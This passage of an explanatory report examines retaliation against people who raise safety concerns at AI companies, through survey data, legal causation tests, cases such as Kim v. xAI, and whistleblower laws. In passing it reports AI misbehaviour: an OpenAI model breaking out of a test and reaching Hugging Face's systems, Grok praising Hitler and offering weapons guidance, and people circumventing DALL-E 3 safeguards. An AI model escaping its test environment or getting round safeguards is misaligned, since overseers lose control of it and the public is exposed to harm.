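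These national figures come from small groups. Of the 750 respondents to the American survey, 23% knew of misconduct, and 67% of those had raised a concern. The American rate therefore seems to be based on only about 115 people, too few for a precise comparison with Britain.

Retaliation in the US is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled between 2013 and 2020, even though figures from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US organisation that surveys employees about workplace ethics, seem to show that it did. Juta CompliNews reported that the retaliation rate in ECI's surveys rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in a later survey. The EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) gave ECI's US rate for 2020 as 79%. But ECI's *GBES 2023* (2023) explains that ECI had changed its questions about retaliation, so global trends from before 2020 aren't available. It put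 the global median at 46%.

The highest rates come from people who had a particular reason to respond. Protect's *Silence in the City 2* (2020) found that about 70% of whistleblowers who called the British charity's advice line had been victimised or dismissed, or had resigned, but people whose managers thanked them for a report have little reason to call. Personnel Today reported that 78% of the 339 people in a British parliamentary group's survey had experienced retaliation.

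The federal survey is probably the best guide to what happens to an ordinary employee who reports a problem under their own name. The board chose people at random, got a fairly high response rate and published its questions. But the survey is 16 years old, and federal employees are much harder to dismiss than most people at private companies.

### Direct managers and the people above them

These studies don't establish that most retaliation comes from the direct manager. In the 2010 federal survey, 28.6% of identified reporters said their supervisor was unhappy with them for reporting, and 28.0% said the same of someone above the supervisor. In 1992, more people named someone higher up (35.8%) than the supervisor (31.2%). Managers who were unhappy with a reporter did not necessarily punish them, and the board's question about reprisals referred only to "management".

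Direct managers may be responsible for much of the minor retaliation and senior officials for more of the severe kind, but none of these studies tested this. Appraisals and work assignments, which supervisors usually control, were among the most common means of reprisal. Suspensions and demotions normally need approval from higher up. The scientists in the 1995 study most often blamed their most serious losses on institutional officials, rather than on colleagues or the people they had accused.

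Coworkers also retaliate. Shunning was the most common form of reprisal in the federal survey, though the board counted shunning by coworkers and managers together. Moving a researcher to a new manager might not help if the rest of the team blames them for a missed launch.

### Whether going outside raises the risk

Famous whistleblowers usually end up reporting to someone outside their organisation. Half of Beri and Baker's 30 cases began with a report to an outsider, and at least 83% ended with one. But PCaW's *Whistleblowing the inside story*, based on calls to the British charity now named Protect, found that the vast majority of people only ever raised a concern internally.

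People who report outside their employer may well have suffered more retaliation, but this wouldn't prove that going outside caused it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people report internally and managers punish 20 of them. Ten of those 20 then go to a regulator or journalist, as do five of the 80 who weren't punished. Of the 15 who went outside, 10 (67%) suffered retaliation, compared with 10 of the 85 (12%) who didn't, even though all the retaliation happened before anyone went outside.

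To separate cause from effect, researchers would need to know whether the retaliation came before or after the outside report. Beri and Baker recorded the first and last recipients of reports, but they don't report how retaliation differed between them. The federal survey can't settle this either, because so few people reported to outsiders. Only 0.6% of those who had seen wrongdoing told the news media, which would be about 30 people.

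The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked the offices of federal inspectors general, which investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, what they would tell someone they deeply cared about who was thinking of making a disclosure to such an office. Many of the 24 offices that replied said they would encourage it, but most added a warning about possible consequences, especially retaliation.

### What the rates mean for an AI researcher

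In the earlier example, a researcher who saw a 30% chance of getting the hacking test finished would report the problem if the risk of retaliation was below about 21%. In the federal figures, the risk of an actual reprisal was about 9% across everyone who reported, assuming that unidentified reporters were safe, but nearly 22% for those whom others had identified, which is just above that threshold. Whether a report is worth making could therefore depend on whether the manager can work out who made it. Leaving a name off the report may not help much if only a handful of people knew that the test had stopped after three days.

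An AI researcher's risk of retaliation could be higher or lower than a federal employee's, partly depending on what counts as a report. Many safety concerns come up in ordinary technical discussions where nobody thinks of them as reports. The retaliation rate might be very low in a survey that counted every such discussion, and much higher in one that counted only complaints to the board or a regulator.

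A useful study at an AI company would include former staff, because a survey of current staff would miss anyone who was dismissed. It would also compare people who raised concerns with similar colleagues who didn't. If 15% of the people who raised concerns got a poor rating the next year, compared with 12% of their colleagues, most of those poor ratings probably had nothing to do with reporting. Companies already have the rating and promotion records for this comparison, but they would also need to know who had raised concerns, and some researchers would not want them to know.

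## How to tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal

A manager who wants to punish a researcher for reporting a problem can usually cite another reason, since almost everyone has missed a deadline or annoyed a colleague. But a company may also have good grounds to dismiss someone who reported a problem, because some of these people are bad at their jobs and others have leaked secrets or mistreated a colleague. A manager can also have both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one. Courts and investigators therefore have to infer the motive from indirect evidence, and there has to be a legal rule for who loses when that evidence is unclear.

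Employers occasionally admit that a complaint led to a dismissal. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right* describes eight engineers whom SpaceX dismissed in 2022 over an open letter criticising Elon Musk's sexual posts on Twitter. SpaceX told four of them that they were being dismissed for writing and distributing the letter, so the main question in their case is whether that was illegal. They sued in 2024 but did not win an appeal to keep the case out of private arbitration until November 2026, and no court has tested their claims yet. Disputes at AI companies are rarely this clear, because the company normally gives a reason unrelated to the report.

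### Timing, ratings and changing explanations

Suppose the researcher who complained about the three-day hacking test loses their job a month later. If they had made no other complaints in two years, an unrelated dismissal would have had only about a 4% chance (1 in 24) of falling in the month after the complaint. Someone who complains every month will always have complained recently, so the timing of their dismissal is almost no evidence of retaliation. The manager may also have planned the dismissal before the complaint, which dated emails could prove.

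Since 2024, California courts have had to presume retaliation in some types of claim if an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected report. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason.

A bad rating that follows a safety report, after several good ones, suggests that the report changed the manager's opinion of the researcher. It might also mean that the researcher moved to a harder job, or that the manager had been too generous before. Poor ratings from before the report are good evidence for the company, unless the researcher had already been raising the same problem informally.

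Investigators also look at how the company treated colleagues who did the same thing but hadn't reported a concern. If five researchers showed drafts to outside academics and the company dismissed only the one who had complained about a test, sharing drafts probably wasn't the whole reason. On a small team, though, there may be no similar colleague to compare.

Whom the company investigated also matters. According to one of the anonymous accounts that AIWI collected, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT in early 2026 with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news. Finding a leaker by running such a search on everybody is ordinary enforcement, but searching only the person who complained may be retaliation even if that person did leak.

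A changing explanation for a dismissal is suspicious, because people who invent a reason often have to revise it when questioned. But managers also soften the truth to spare an employee's feelings and are blunter with lawyers later. A change from "this isn't working out" to a list of missed deadlines is therefore much less suspicious than a change from poor performance to budget cuts.

A reason can be wrong without being a pretext. If a manager fires a researcher because of a sincere but mistaken belief that the researcher leaked test logs, the dismissal is unfair, but it isn't retaliation.

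### The contributing-factor test

California's main whistleblower law uses a contributing-factor test. The researcher must first show that they made a protected disclosure, which generally means they had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation of the law. They must also show that the company took an adverse action against them.

Next, the researcher has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in that action. It doesn't have to be the main reason. The researcher can meet this standard even if the manager was already annoyed about late work, as long as the complaint about the hacking test helped tip the decision.

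The burden of proof then moves to the company. It must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action, for legitimate and independent reasons, even if the researcher had reported nothing. California judges tell juries that this means "highly probable", a much higher standard than more likely than not. One justification for this burden is that the company has the emails and ratings, and knows who made the decision.

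Wallen Lawson, the plaintiff in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), used his employer's ethics hotline to report that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the company wouldn't have to buy back unsold stock. PPG investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but let him keep supervising and evaluating Lawson. Some months later, PPG dismissed Lawson for missing his targets.

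A lower court ruled for PPG because Lawson had not shown that the missed targets were a pretext. California's Supreme Court held that he didn't have to show this. Even if he had missed his targets, he could win by showing that his report had also contributed to his dismissal, unless PPG proved that it would have dismissed him anyway. The court did not decide whether PPG had retaliated.

### The but-for test

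Under the stricter but-for test, the researcher must prove that the dismissal would not have happened without the report. The report doesn't have to be the only reason, since a dismissal can have more than one necessary cause. But if the manager would have dismissed the researcher for late work alone, the researcher loses, even if the manager was also furious about the report.

The table compares the tests using invented numbers. Each row shows how likely a court considers three possibilities: the report played no part in the dismissal, it played a part but the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway, or the company would not have dismissed the researcher without it.

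| What the evidence is like | No part | Some part, same result | Made the difference | Contributing-factor test | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry emails about the report, few records of poor work | 10% | 20% | 70% | Researcher wins | Researcher wins |
| Angry emails, some records of poor work | 20% | 40% | 40% | Researcher wins | Company wins |
| Angry emails, thorough records of poor work | 20% | 70% | 10% | Company wins | Company wins |
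| No sign that the manager cared about the report | 60% | 20% | 20% | Company wins | Company wins |

In the second row, the researcher can't show that the report probably made the difference, because the chance that it did is only 40%. But the report very probably played some part (80%), and the 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway isn't "highly probable". The choice of test therefore matters most when motives are mixed and records are mediocre, which may be quite common. Courts don't assign percentages like these.

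The best argument for the but-for test is that employees could abuse a weaker one. In a 2013 case about discrimination complaints, the US Supreme Court worried that an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work might make an unfounded complaint first and call the dismissal retaliation. Under the contributing-factor test, a company can still dismiss such a person, but it needs good records. Managers, however, can abuse the but-for test, because a manager who keeps a list of everyone's small failings can usually point to one that might have been enough for dismissal.

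### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, contains the most detailed public allegations that a manager at a frontier AI company dismissed someone for raising safety concerns. The following account comes from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in a California court on June 9. It contains his allegations, not findings.

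Kim, an engineer, joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and at first reported directly to Musk. In December 2024 the company promoted him to lead research tools, and he started reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. Around then he began to complain that safety work had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He took these concerns to Ba and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. Ba, who had earlier said that "AI will kill us all anyway", called AI safety "useless".

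In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public and called itself "MechaHitler", and Kim moved to the safety team full time. In August he sent xAI's legal department a written report on how Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy.

On Friday, September 12, Kim updated Musk on the project. Musk told him that Ba had been unable to name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks were planning a demonstration for around the following week. But on Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him that the safety project was "not working out", and said they should go their separate ways. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired.

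Hendrycks called Kim later that night. He said he had argued with Ba again, and that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

If this account is accurate, the timing supports Kim's claim of retaliation. Ba dismissed him one working day after he met Musk and well within 90 days of the written report. But Kim had been complaining for about nine months, so almost any dismissal in 2025 would have come soon after a complaint. xAI could reasonably argue that Ba would have dismissed him sooner if the complaints were the reason.

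Kim's lawyers say Musk wanted xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Kim's complaints drew attention to Ba's failure to follow those instructions. If so, Ba would have had a personal reason to stop Kim from presenting his findings to Musk and other leaders, whether or not he disliked safety work. This argument depends on Ba having known what Kim was telling Musk, but Kim doesn't say in the complaint whether Ba knew about Friday's meeting.

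Kim has good evidence that he performed well, but it is somewhat out of date. He cites his promotion and colleagues' praise for the tools he built, but no written review of his work on the safety team, which he had joined full time only two months before his dismissal. xAI could argue that he built excellent tools but his safety project was failing. It would then have to explain why Ba dismissed a valued engineer on the spot instead of moving him back to his old job.

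There is little evidence about how comparable colleagues were treated. Hendrycks had raised similar concerns and argued with Ba on the night of Kim's dismissal, and Kim doesn't say that Ba punished Hendrycks. But Hendrycks was an adviser and may not have depended on Ba. Kim also says that most of the safety team left after his dismissal, but doesn't say whether they resigned.

Ba's changing explanations could be Kim's best evidence. Kim says that Ba also made and withdrew several false accusations during the meeting, but doesn't say what they were. Much of the evidence about Ba's explanations depends on the testimony of Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The center named Kim its president the week before he sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI's lawyers will presumably say that Kim's main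 witness is now his colleague. Hendrycks's testimony would be much more convincing if he wrote anything down in September 2025, long before Kim's appointment.

Kim also claims that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. Under the contributing-factor test, this motive doesn't necessarily hurt his case, because his report only has to have played some part in the dismissal. It also isn't an obviously legitimate reason for xAI to use in its defense. Under a but-for test, xAI could argue that it would have dismissed him over the equity alone, but it would then practically be admitting to another of his claims.

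Kim may find it harder to show that his reports were protected. He says he reasonably believed that xAI was violating laws on weapons information, consumer protection and unfair competition. He also cites a passage in California's Government Code that says nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. xAI could reply that a biased chatbot and a tiny safety team broke none of these laws. California's newer AI safety law, SB 53, took effect after his dismissal. A court could therefore reject his whistleblower claims without deciding why Ba dismissed him.

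xAI might also point to what Kim wrote at the time. On October 3, 2025, he posted on X that September had been his last month at the company, where his team had built "some of the world's best systems". The opening lines, which LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* quotes, are cheerful and don't mention a dismissal. This is weak evidence against him, since people who need a new job have good reason to sound positive about the old one.

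Outsiders still don't know xAI's side. xAI and SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, did not immediately respond to Reuters when Kim sued. On October 16, Kim and a SpaceX senior manager for government relations, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, both testified to the New York City Council. SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and came only after the council issued a subpoena, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*. Asked about Kim's dismissal, Castillo Madrid said she did not know about it. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, later told journalists she believed Castillo Madrid was lying under oath, Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety*.

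It's plausible that Castillo Madrid didn't know why xAI had dismissed an engineer months before SpaceX bought the company. It would be more surprising if she had never heard of a lawsuit that named her own employer four months earlier. Either way, her answer isn't evidence about what Ba was thinking.

Ba left xAI in February 2026 and returned to the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express. He is not a defendant, so xAI and SpaceX have to defend a decision by someone who no longer works for them. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public ruling on Kim's claims, and neither company appears to have given its own reason for the dismissal. Kim's case would be much weaker if an email from August showed that Ba already planned to end the project for technical reasons, and much stronger if someone had complained in an email that Kim had gone to Musk.

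### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He was a researcher on its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The Information reported at the time that the company accused him of leaking.

Aschenbrenner gave his version to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he shared the memo with some board members, and HR gave him a formal warning for doing so. Months later, OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent a planning document about safety to three outside researchers for comments. He said that he had removed anything sensitive, that colleagues often shared drafts this way, and that a company lawyer had asked him about his loyalty.

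He also says OpenAI told him that the memo was a major reason he was dismissed rather than warned again. If he could prove that, he could easily show that the memo contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to show that it would have dismissed him for the outside document alone. The best evidence would be how it had treated other people who shared similar documents. He might still lose under California's law if weak security at a private company didn't violate any law.

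An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner doesn't appear to have sued, so no court has examined the document or the memo. The dismissal didn't end his career, and he went on to found an investment firm.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who led the team that wrote rules for how people may use its products. She had objected to the launch of "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep the content away from teenagers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

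OpenAI accused an executive it dismissed of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. The company had a legitimate and independent reason to dismiss her if the accusation is true and it normally dismisses executives for such conduct. It might not have had such a reason if someone revived an old grievance because she had become inconvenient.

Her case is also difficult because the male colleague, or someone on his behalf, had reported something too. A company that ignored a discrimination complaint because the accused executive had raised safety concerns would fail the person who complained. To judge the dismissal, an outsider would need to know when the complaint arrived, who investigated it, and whether the investigators knew about her objections. OpenAI has published none of this, and it has a duty to protect the privacy of the people involved.

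### Timnit Gebru's disputed resignation

Google and Timnit Gebru disagree even about whether the company dismissed her. In 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues about the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Her manager approved it, according to AIWI, but more senior executives blocked publication. They told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff.

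Gebru replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met her conditions, which included telling her who had criticised the paper. She also emailed a group of colleagues to criticise how Google treated women and minorities. An executive replied that Google accepted her resignation with immediate effect, partly because of the group email. Gebru says she never resigned.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that Gebru's paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks. Both criticisms could be accurate, and an employer can generally decline to publish a paper. But Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers of his own papers had checked for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If that was normal, Google held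 Gebru's paper to an unusual standard, though this wouldn't prove its motive.

Her direct manager, Samy Bengio, said publicly that he was stunned by her departure and left Google the next year. AIWI reports that 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her and that members of Congress made inquiries. Google reviewed the matter and announced changes to how it handles departures, but did not publish its findings.

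### Shane Jones, who stayed at Microsoft

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found in December 2023 that people could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator used in Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, his manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted him to delete the letter, and he did.

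Jones then wrote to members of Congress in January 2024. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, and he published those letters. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. AIWI still listed him as a Microsoft employee in March 2026.

His case shows that someone can publicly criticise a large AI company's product and keep their job for at least two years. He may still have faced milder retaliation, since outsiders can't see his ratings or bonuses. He was also safer than most, because he didn't work on Copilot Designer and had tested it in his spare time, so his reports weren't about his own manager's decisions. Dismissing him just after he had written to a regulator would also have looked very bad for the company.

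### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI found more than 70 cases related to AI safety or major technology companies, then concentrated on those about AI safety or frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it had published 22, six of which name the whistleblower. It did not ask the companies to review what it had written, only the named whistleblowers, not all of whom replied. The collection is therefore better evidence of what whistleblowers experienced than of why managers acted as they did.

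The outcomes for the six named people vary. Three founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, and Jones kept his job. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, says he faced surveillance and sanctions. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 but was still unemployed when AIWI published its summary, so a legal victory may do little for someone's career.

AIWI reports that all six cases led to some change or consequence at the company, but it counts public or regulatory scrutiny as a consequence, and almost any case well known enough to make the list would have drawn such scrutiny.

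Only some of the named cases can help with judging dismissals. Neither Jack Poulson nor Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, claims to have been dismissed. Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China after asking for answers for about a month, and Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI.

The anonymous cases are even less useful for this purpose, because nobody can check what later happened to people whose names aren't known. They come from press reports between March 2025 and February 2026, six about OpenAI and five about xAI. They do help with some of the surrounding facts, such as the size of xAI's safety organisation, which insiders said had only two or three people for most of 2025. This fits Kim's complaint about resources, but it isn't evidence about Ba's motive.

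### How much a single manager decided

No one has established, in any of the cases at AI companies, that a direct manager acting alone dismissed someone for raising a safety concern. Kim's allegations come closest, but Ba was a co-founder who could apparently dismiss an engineer in a single meeting, a power most managers don't have. Musk, who could have reversed the decision, never answered Kim's message. He may have agreed with Ba, been busy, or never read it.

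Executives above Gebru's direct manager ended her employment, although her manager supported her. Jones's manager passed on a demand from the lawyers. Aschenbrenner mostly describes actions by the personnel department and the company's leaders. Nobody has said publicly who decided to dismiss Beiermeister.

A direct manager can also cause a dismissal without making the decision. Suppose the manager in the hacking-test example gives the researcher a bad rating in revenge, and an executive who has never heard of the complaint later dismisses everyone with a bad rating. The executive acted honestly, but the researcher still lost the job because of the complaint. US courts sometimes hold the employer responsible under what lawyers call the "cat's paw" theory. But if the manager gave the rating nine months earlier, the researcher may not realise there is anything to challenge.

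The two sides agree on only a few facts. Kim, Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister and Gebru all raised objections and then left their companies, at least three of them against their will. OpenAI and Google say they had other reasons, and xAI has given no reason in public. No court appears to have ruled on the motive in any of the four cases. To do so, a court would need to know who first proposed the dismissal, when, and what that person had heard about the report.

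## What the law protects and what Congress has been asked to add

A researcher can prove that a company dismissed them for reporting a problem and still lose in court, because legal protection depends on what they reported, what their job was and whom they told. Laws also differ in what a worker must prove about the employer's motive and in what the worker receives if they win.

The table compares California's general whistleblower law with SB 53, the state's frontier AI act. It also covers the European Union's rules and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025), a US congressional bill that has not become law.

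| Law | What a worker can report | Who has protection | To whom | Proof of retaliation | What the worker can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Violations of law | Employees | Government, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Contributing-factor test | Job back, lost pay, damages |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of the act | Employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | Contributing-factor test | Court order against the retaliation, legal fees |
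| EU rules | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Employees, contractors, trainees, applicants, former staff | The company or an authority, and sometimes the public | Employer must justify the harm | Depends on the country |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Violations of federal law, security lapses, neglected dangers | Current and former employees and contractors | A superior, a colleague who can act, regulators, police, Congress | Contributing-factor test | Job back, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

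### Gaps in existing US law

No single federal law protects everyone who reports a danger at work. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" only when government employees make them. Private employees are protected when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, but reports about a dangerous AI model usually aren't covered. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

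Staff at publicly traded companies have a little more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed, may cover them if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Suppose a listed company ran the hacking test for three days but told investors it had run all ten. A researcher who reported the lie might be protected, but one who reported only that three days was too short would not.

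Under the same act, anyone who retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of the Senate bill. But an honestly run three-day test is very unlikely to be a federal offence, and the provision doesn't cover a report to Congress.

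Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, because its labour law also covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer is creating a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois added similar wording to its whistleblower law in January 2025. A researcher in New York or Illinois could therefore have protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous test, while one in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters, would have to rely on SB 53.

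### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model or a model theft that leads to deaths. A researcher who runs hacking tests is probably covered. An engineer who trains the model and sees the test logs might not be, and the law doesn't cover contractors.

The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. A risk that the model could disable a hospital's computers and cause $200 million in damage would not count as catastrophic unless the same incident might also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, because the act's threshold for damage is $1 billion.

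This threshold is especially difficult for someone reporting an unfinished test. The remaining seven days of testing were supposed to measure how much damage the model could do, so the researcher may be unable to say whether it could cause a catastrophe. A court might accept rising scores as reasonable cause, or it might call the fear speculative.

A researcher who reports a violation of the act does not have to show that the danger is large enough to qualify. If the company promised ten days of testing in its published framework and ran three, the researcher can report the broken promise. If a manager recorded the test as complete and the company repeated this in a public report, the researcher can report a false statement, which makes the report easier to protect.

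SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send the reporting employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors at least every three months, excluding any whom the report accuses. This would let a report about the shortened test bypass a hostile manager, though three months could easily be too late to affect a release.

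Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must also publish an annual summary of the reports that covered employees make to the state. This could become the first official count of such reports, although it won't include reports made only within a company.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which are also frontier safety laws, matter to whistleblowers partly because they create new legal duties. Once the law requires a company to follow its own safety plan, a researcher who reports that it hasn't done so is reporting a violation of law, as most whistleblower laws require for protection.

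### The EU rules

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive protects a much wider group of people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants and unpaid trainees. It protects them only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach.

A company can breach the AI Act without causing a catastrophe. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models with methods that reflect the state of the art, and to reduce serious risks. A hacking test that stopped while scores were still climbing might not meet that standard, even if nobody lied about it. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules as a breach, including when the company has followed their wording.

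The researcher also has less to prove. Once they show that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court must presume the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove it had good grounds for its action. Under the contributing-factor test, by contrast, the worker must first produce evidence connecting the report to the harm.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises companies that make general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can file reports and exchange further messages with the office without giving their names. Gitau and colleagues call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI.

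The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so a researcher in Paris or Dublin can rely on it more easily than one in San Francisco. An American employee could use the reporting tool but would probably struggle to enforce EU protection against an American employer. Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU, though British law protects some reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

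### What S. 1792 would protect

Senator Grassley introduced S. 1792 on May 15, 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect reports of three things: violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, and a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI poses a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety. The bill doesn't require the danger to involve 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

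The security provision in S. 1792 closely fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo, which argued that OpenAI was too weakly defended against theft by foreign governments. He would have had a much stronger argument that the memo was a protected report under the bill than under a law that covers only violations. The bill might not have protected the planning document he sent to outside researchers, because they had no authority to fix anything.

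A worker only needs to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these categories. If another team had run the missing seven days of the hacking test without the researcher's knowledge, the researcher would have been wrong about the danger but could still be protected.

Read literally, however, the words "failure to appropriately respond" may not cover a researcher who is the first to report a danger, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. The researcher could argue that stopping the test was itself the failure. But a company could also hold a short meeting about the test, release the model anyway and call the meeting an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues say this wording has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, and they expect courts to take years to settle what it means.

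### The Labor Department and the disputed deadline

Under S. 1792, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the US Department of Labor, through a procedure Congress created for the aviation industry. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe the worker, the department orders the employer to reinstate them and pay compensation. Both sides then have 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, according to govinfo, the government's document archive. Under the aviation statute, an objection doesn't suspend the reinstatement order.

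If the department hasn't reached a final decision within 180 days, the worker can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a campaign page for the bill, describes this as a protection against long administrative delays.

Published accounts disagree about how long a worker has to bring a case. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives six years, while the National Whistleblower Center gives a minimum of three. Gitau and colleagues describe six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the relevant facts, whichever is later, with an absolute limit of ten. That seems the best reading of the clauses, because if the earlier date applied, no case could be brought after six years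 and the ten-year limit would be pointless.

But all of these limits apply only to the later lawsuit. The worker must first file a complaint, and for that step the bill borrows the aviation procedure, which allows 90 days from when the worker learns of the employer's decision, according to the federal regulations on the eCFR. A researcher who relied on the six-year figure and waited until their shares had vested would probably lose the right to sue.

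The short deadline is particularly hard on people who suffer minor retaliation. A researcher who gets a poor rating in January might not suspect that it is connected to the hacking test until a colleague mentions the connection in June. A dismissal in September would probably start a new 90-day period, but only for a complaint about the dismissal.

### Double back pay, waivers and arbitration

A worker who won under S. 1792 would get their job back with the seniority they would have had, twice the pay they lost, compensation for other harm, and legal costs. If a dismissed researcher lost $300,000 in salary before winning, the company would owe $600,000 in back pay, plus interest.

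Doubling back pay may not fully compensate researchers who are paid partly in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which a typical Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court left equity out of back pay, doubling the rest would give the researcher only about one year's total pay for each year out of work, and nothing for any rise in the value of the lost shares. The bill doesn't mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested shares as thin and contested.

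No contract could take away these rights, not even an agreement to settle disputes through private arbitration first. The engineers SpaceX fired over an open letter spent more than two years fighting to keep their case in court. A ban on forced arbitration would spare AI workers that fight and make more of the evidence public.

### S. 1792 in Congress

S. 1792 is still in the Senate committee that deals with labour. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written to that committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

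In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure avoids a long debate but fails if a single senator objects. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different AI bill this way that same month, objecting to its requirement that developers build an emergency off switch into their models. Grassley's attempt evidently failed too, since his bill was still pending in November.

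The defence bill was also unfinished at the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add chip export limits to the bill. There is no public sign that negotiators have agreed to include the whistleblower amendment. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

A sponsor would have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee. But its chances may improve, because it has supporters in both parties and incoming Democratic leaders have promised much more oversight of AI companies.

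### How federal AI bills could affect state protections

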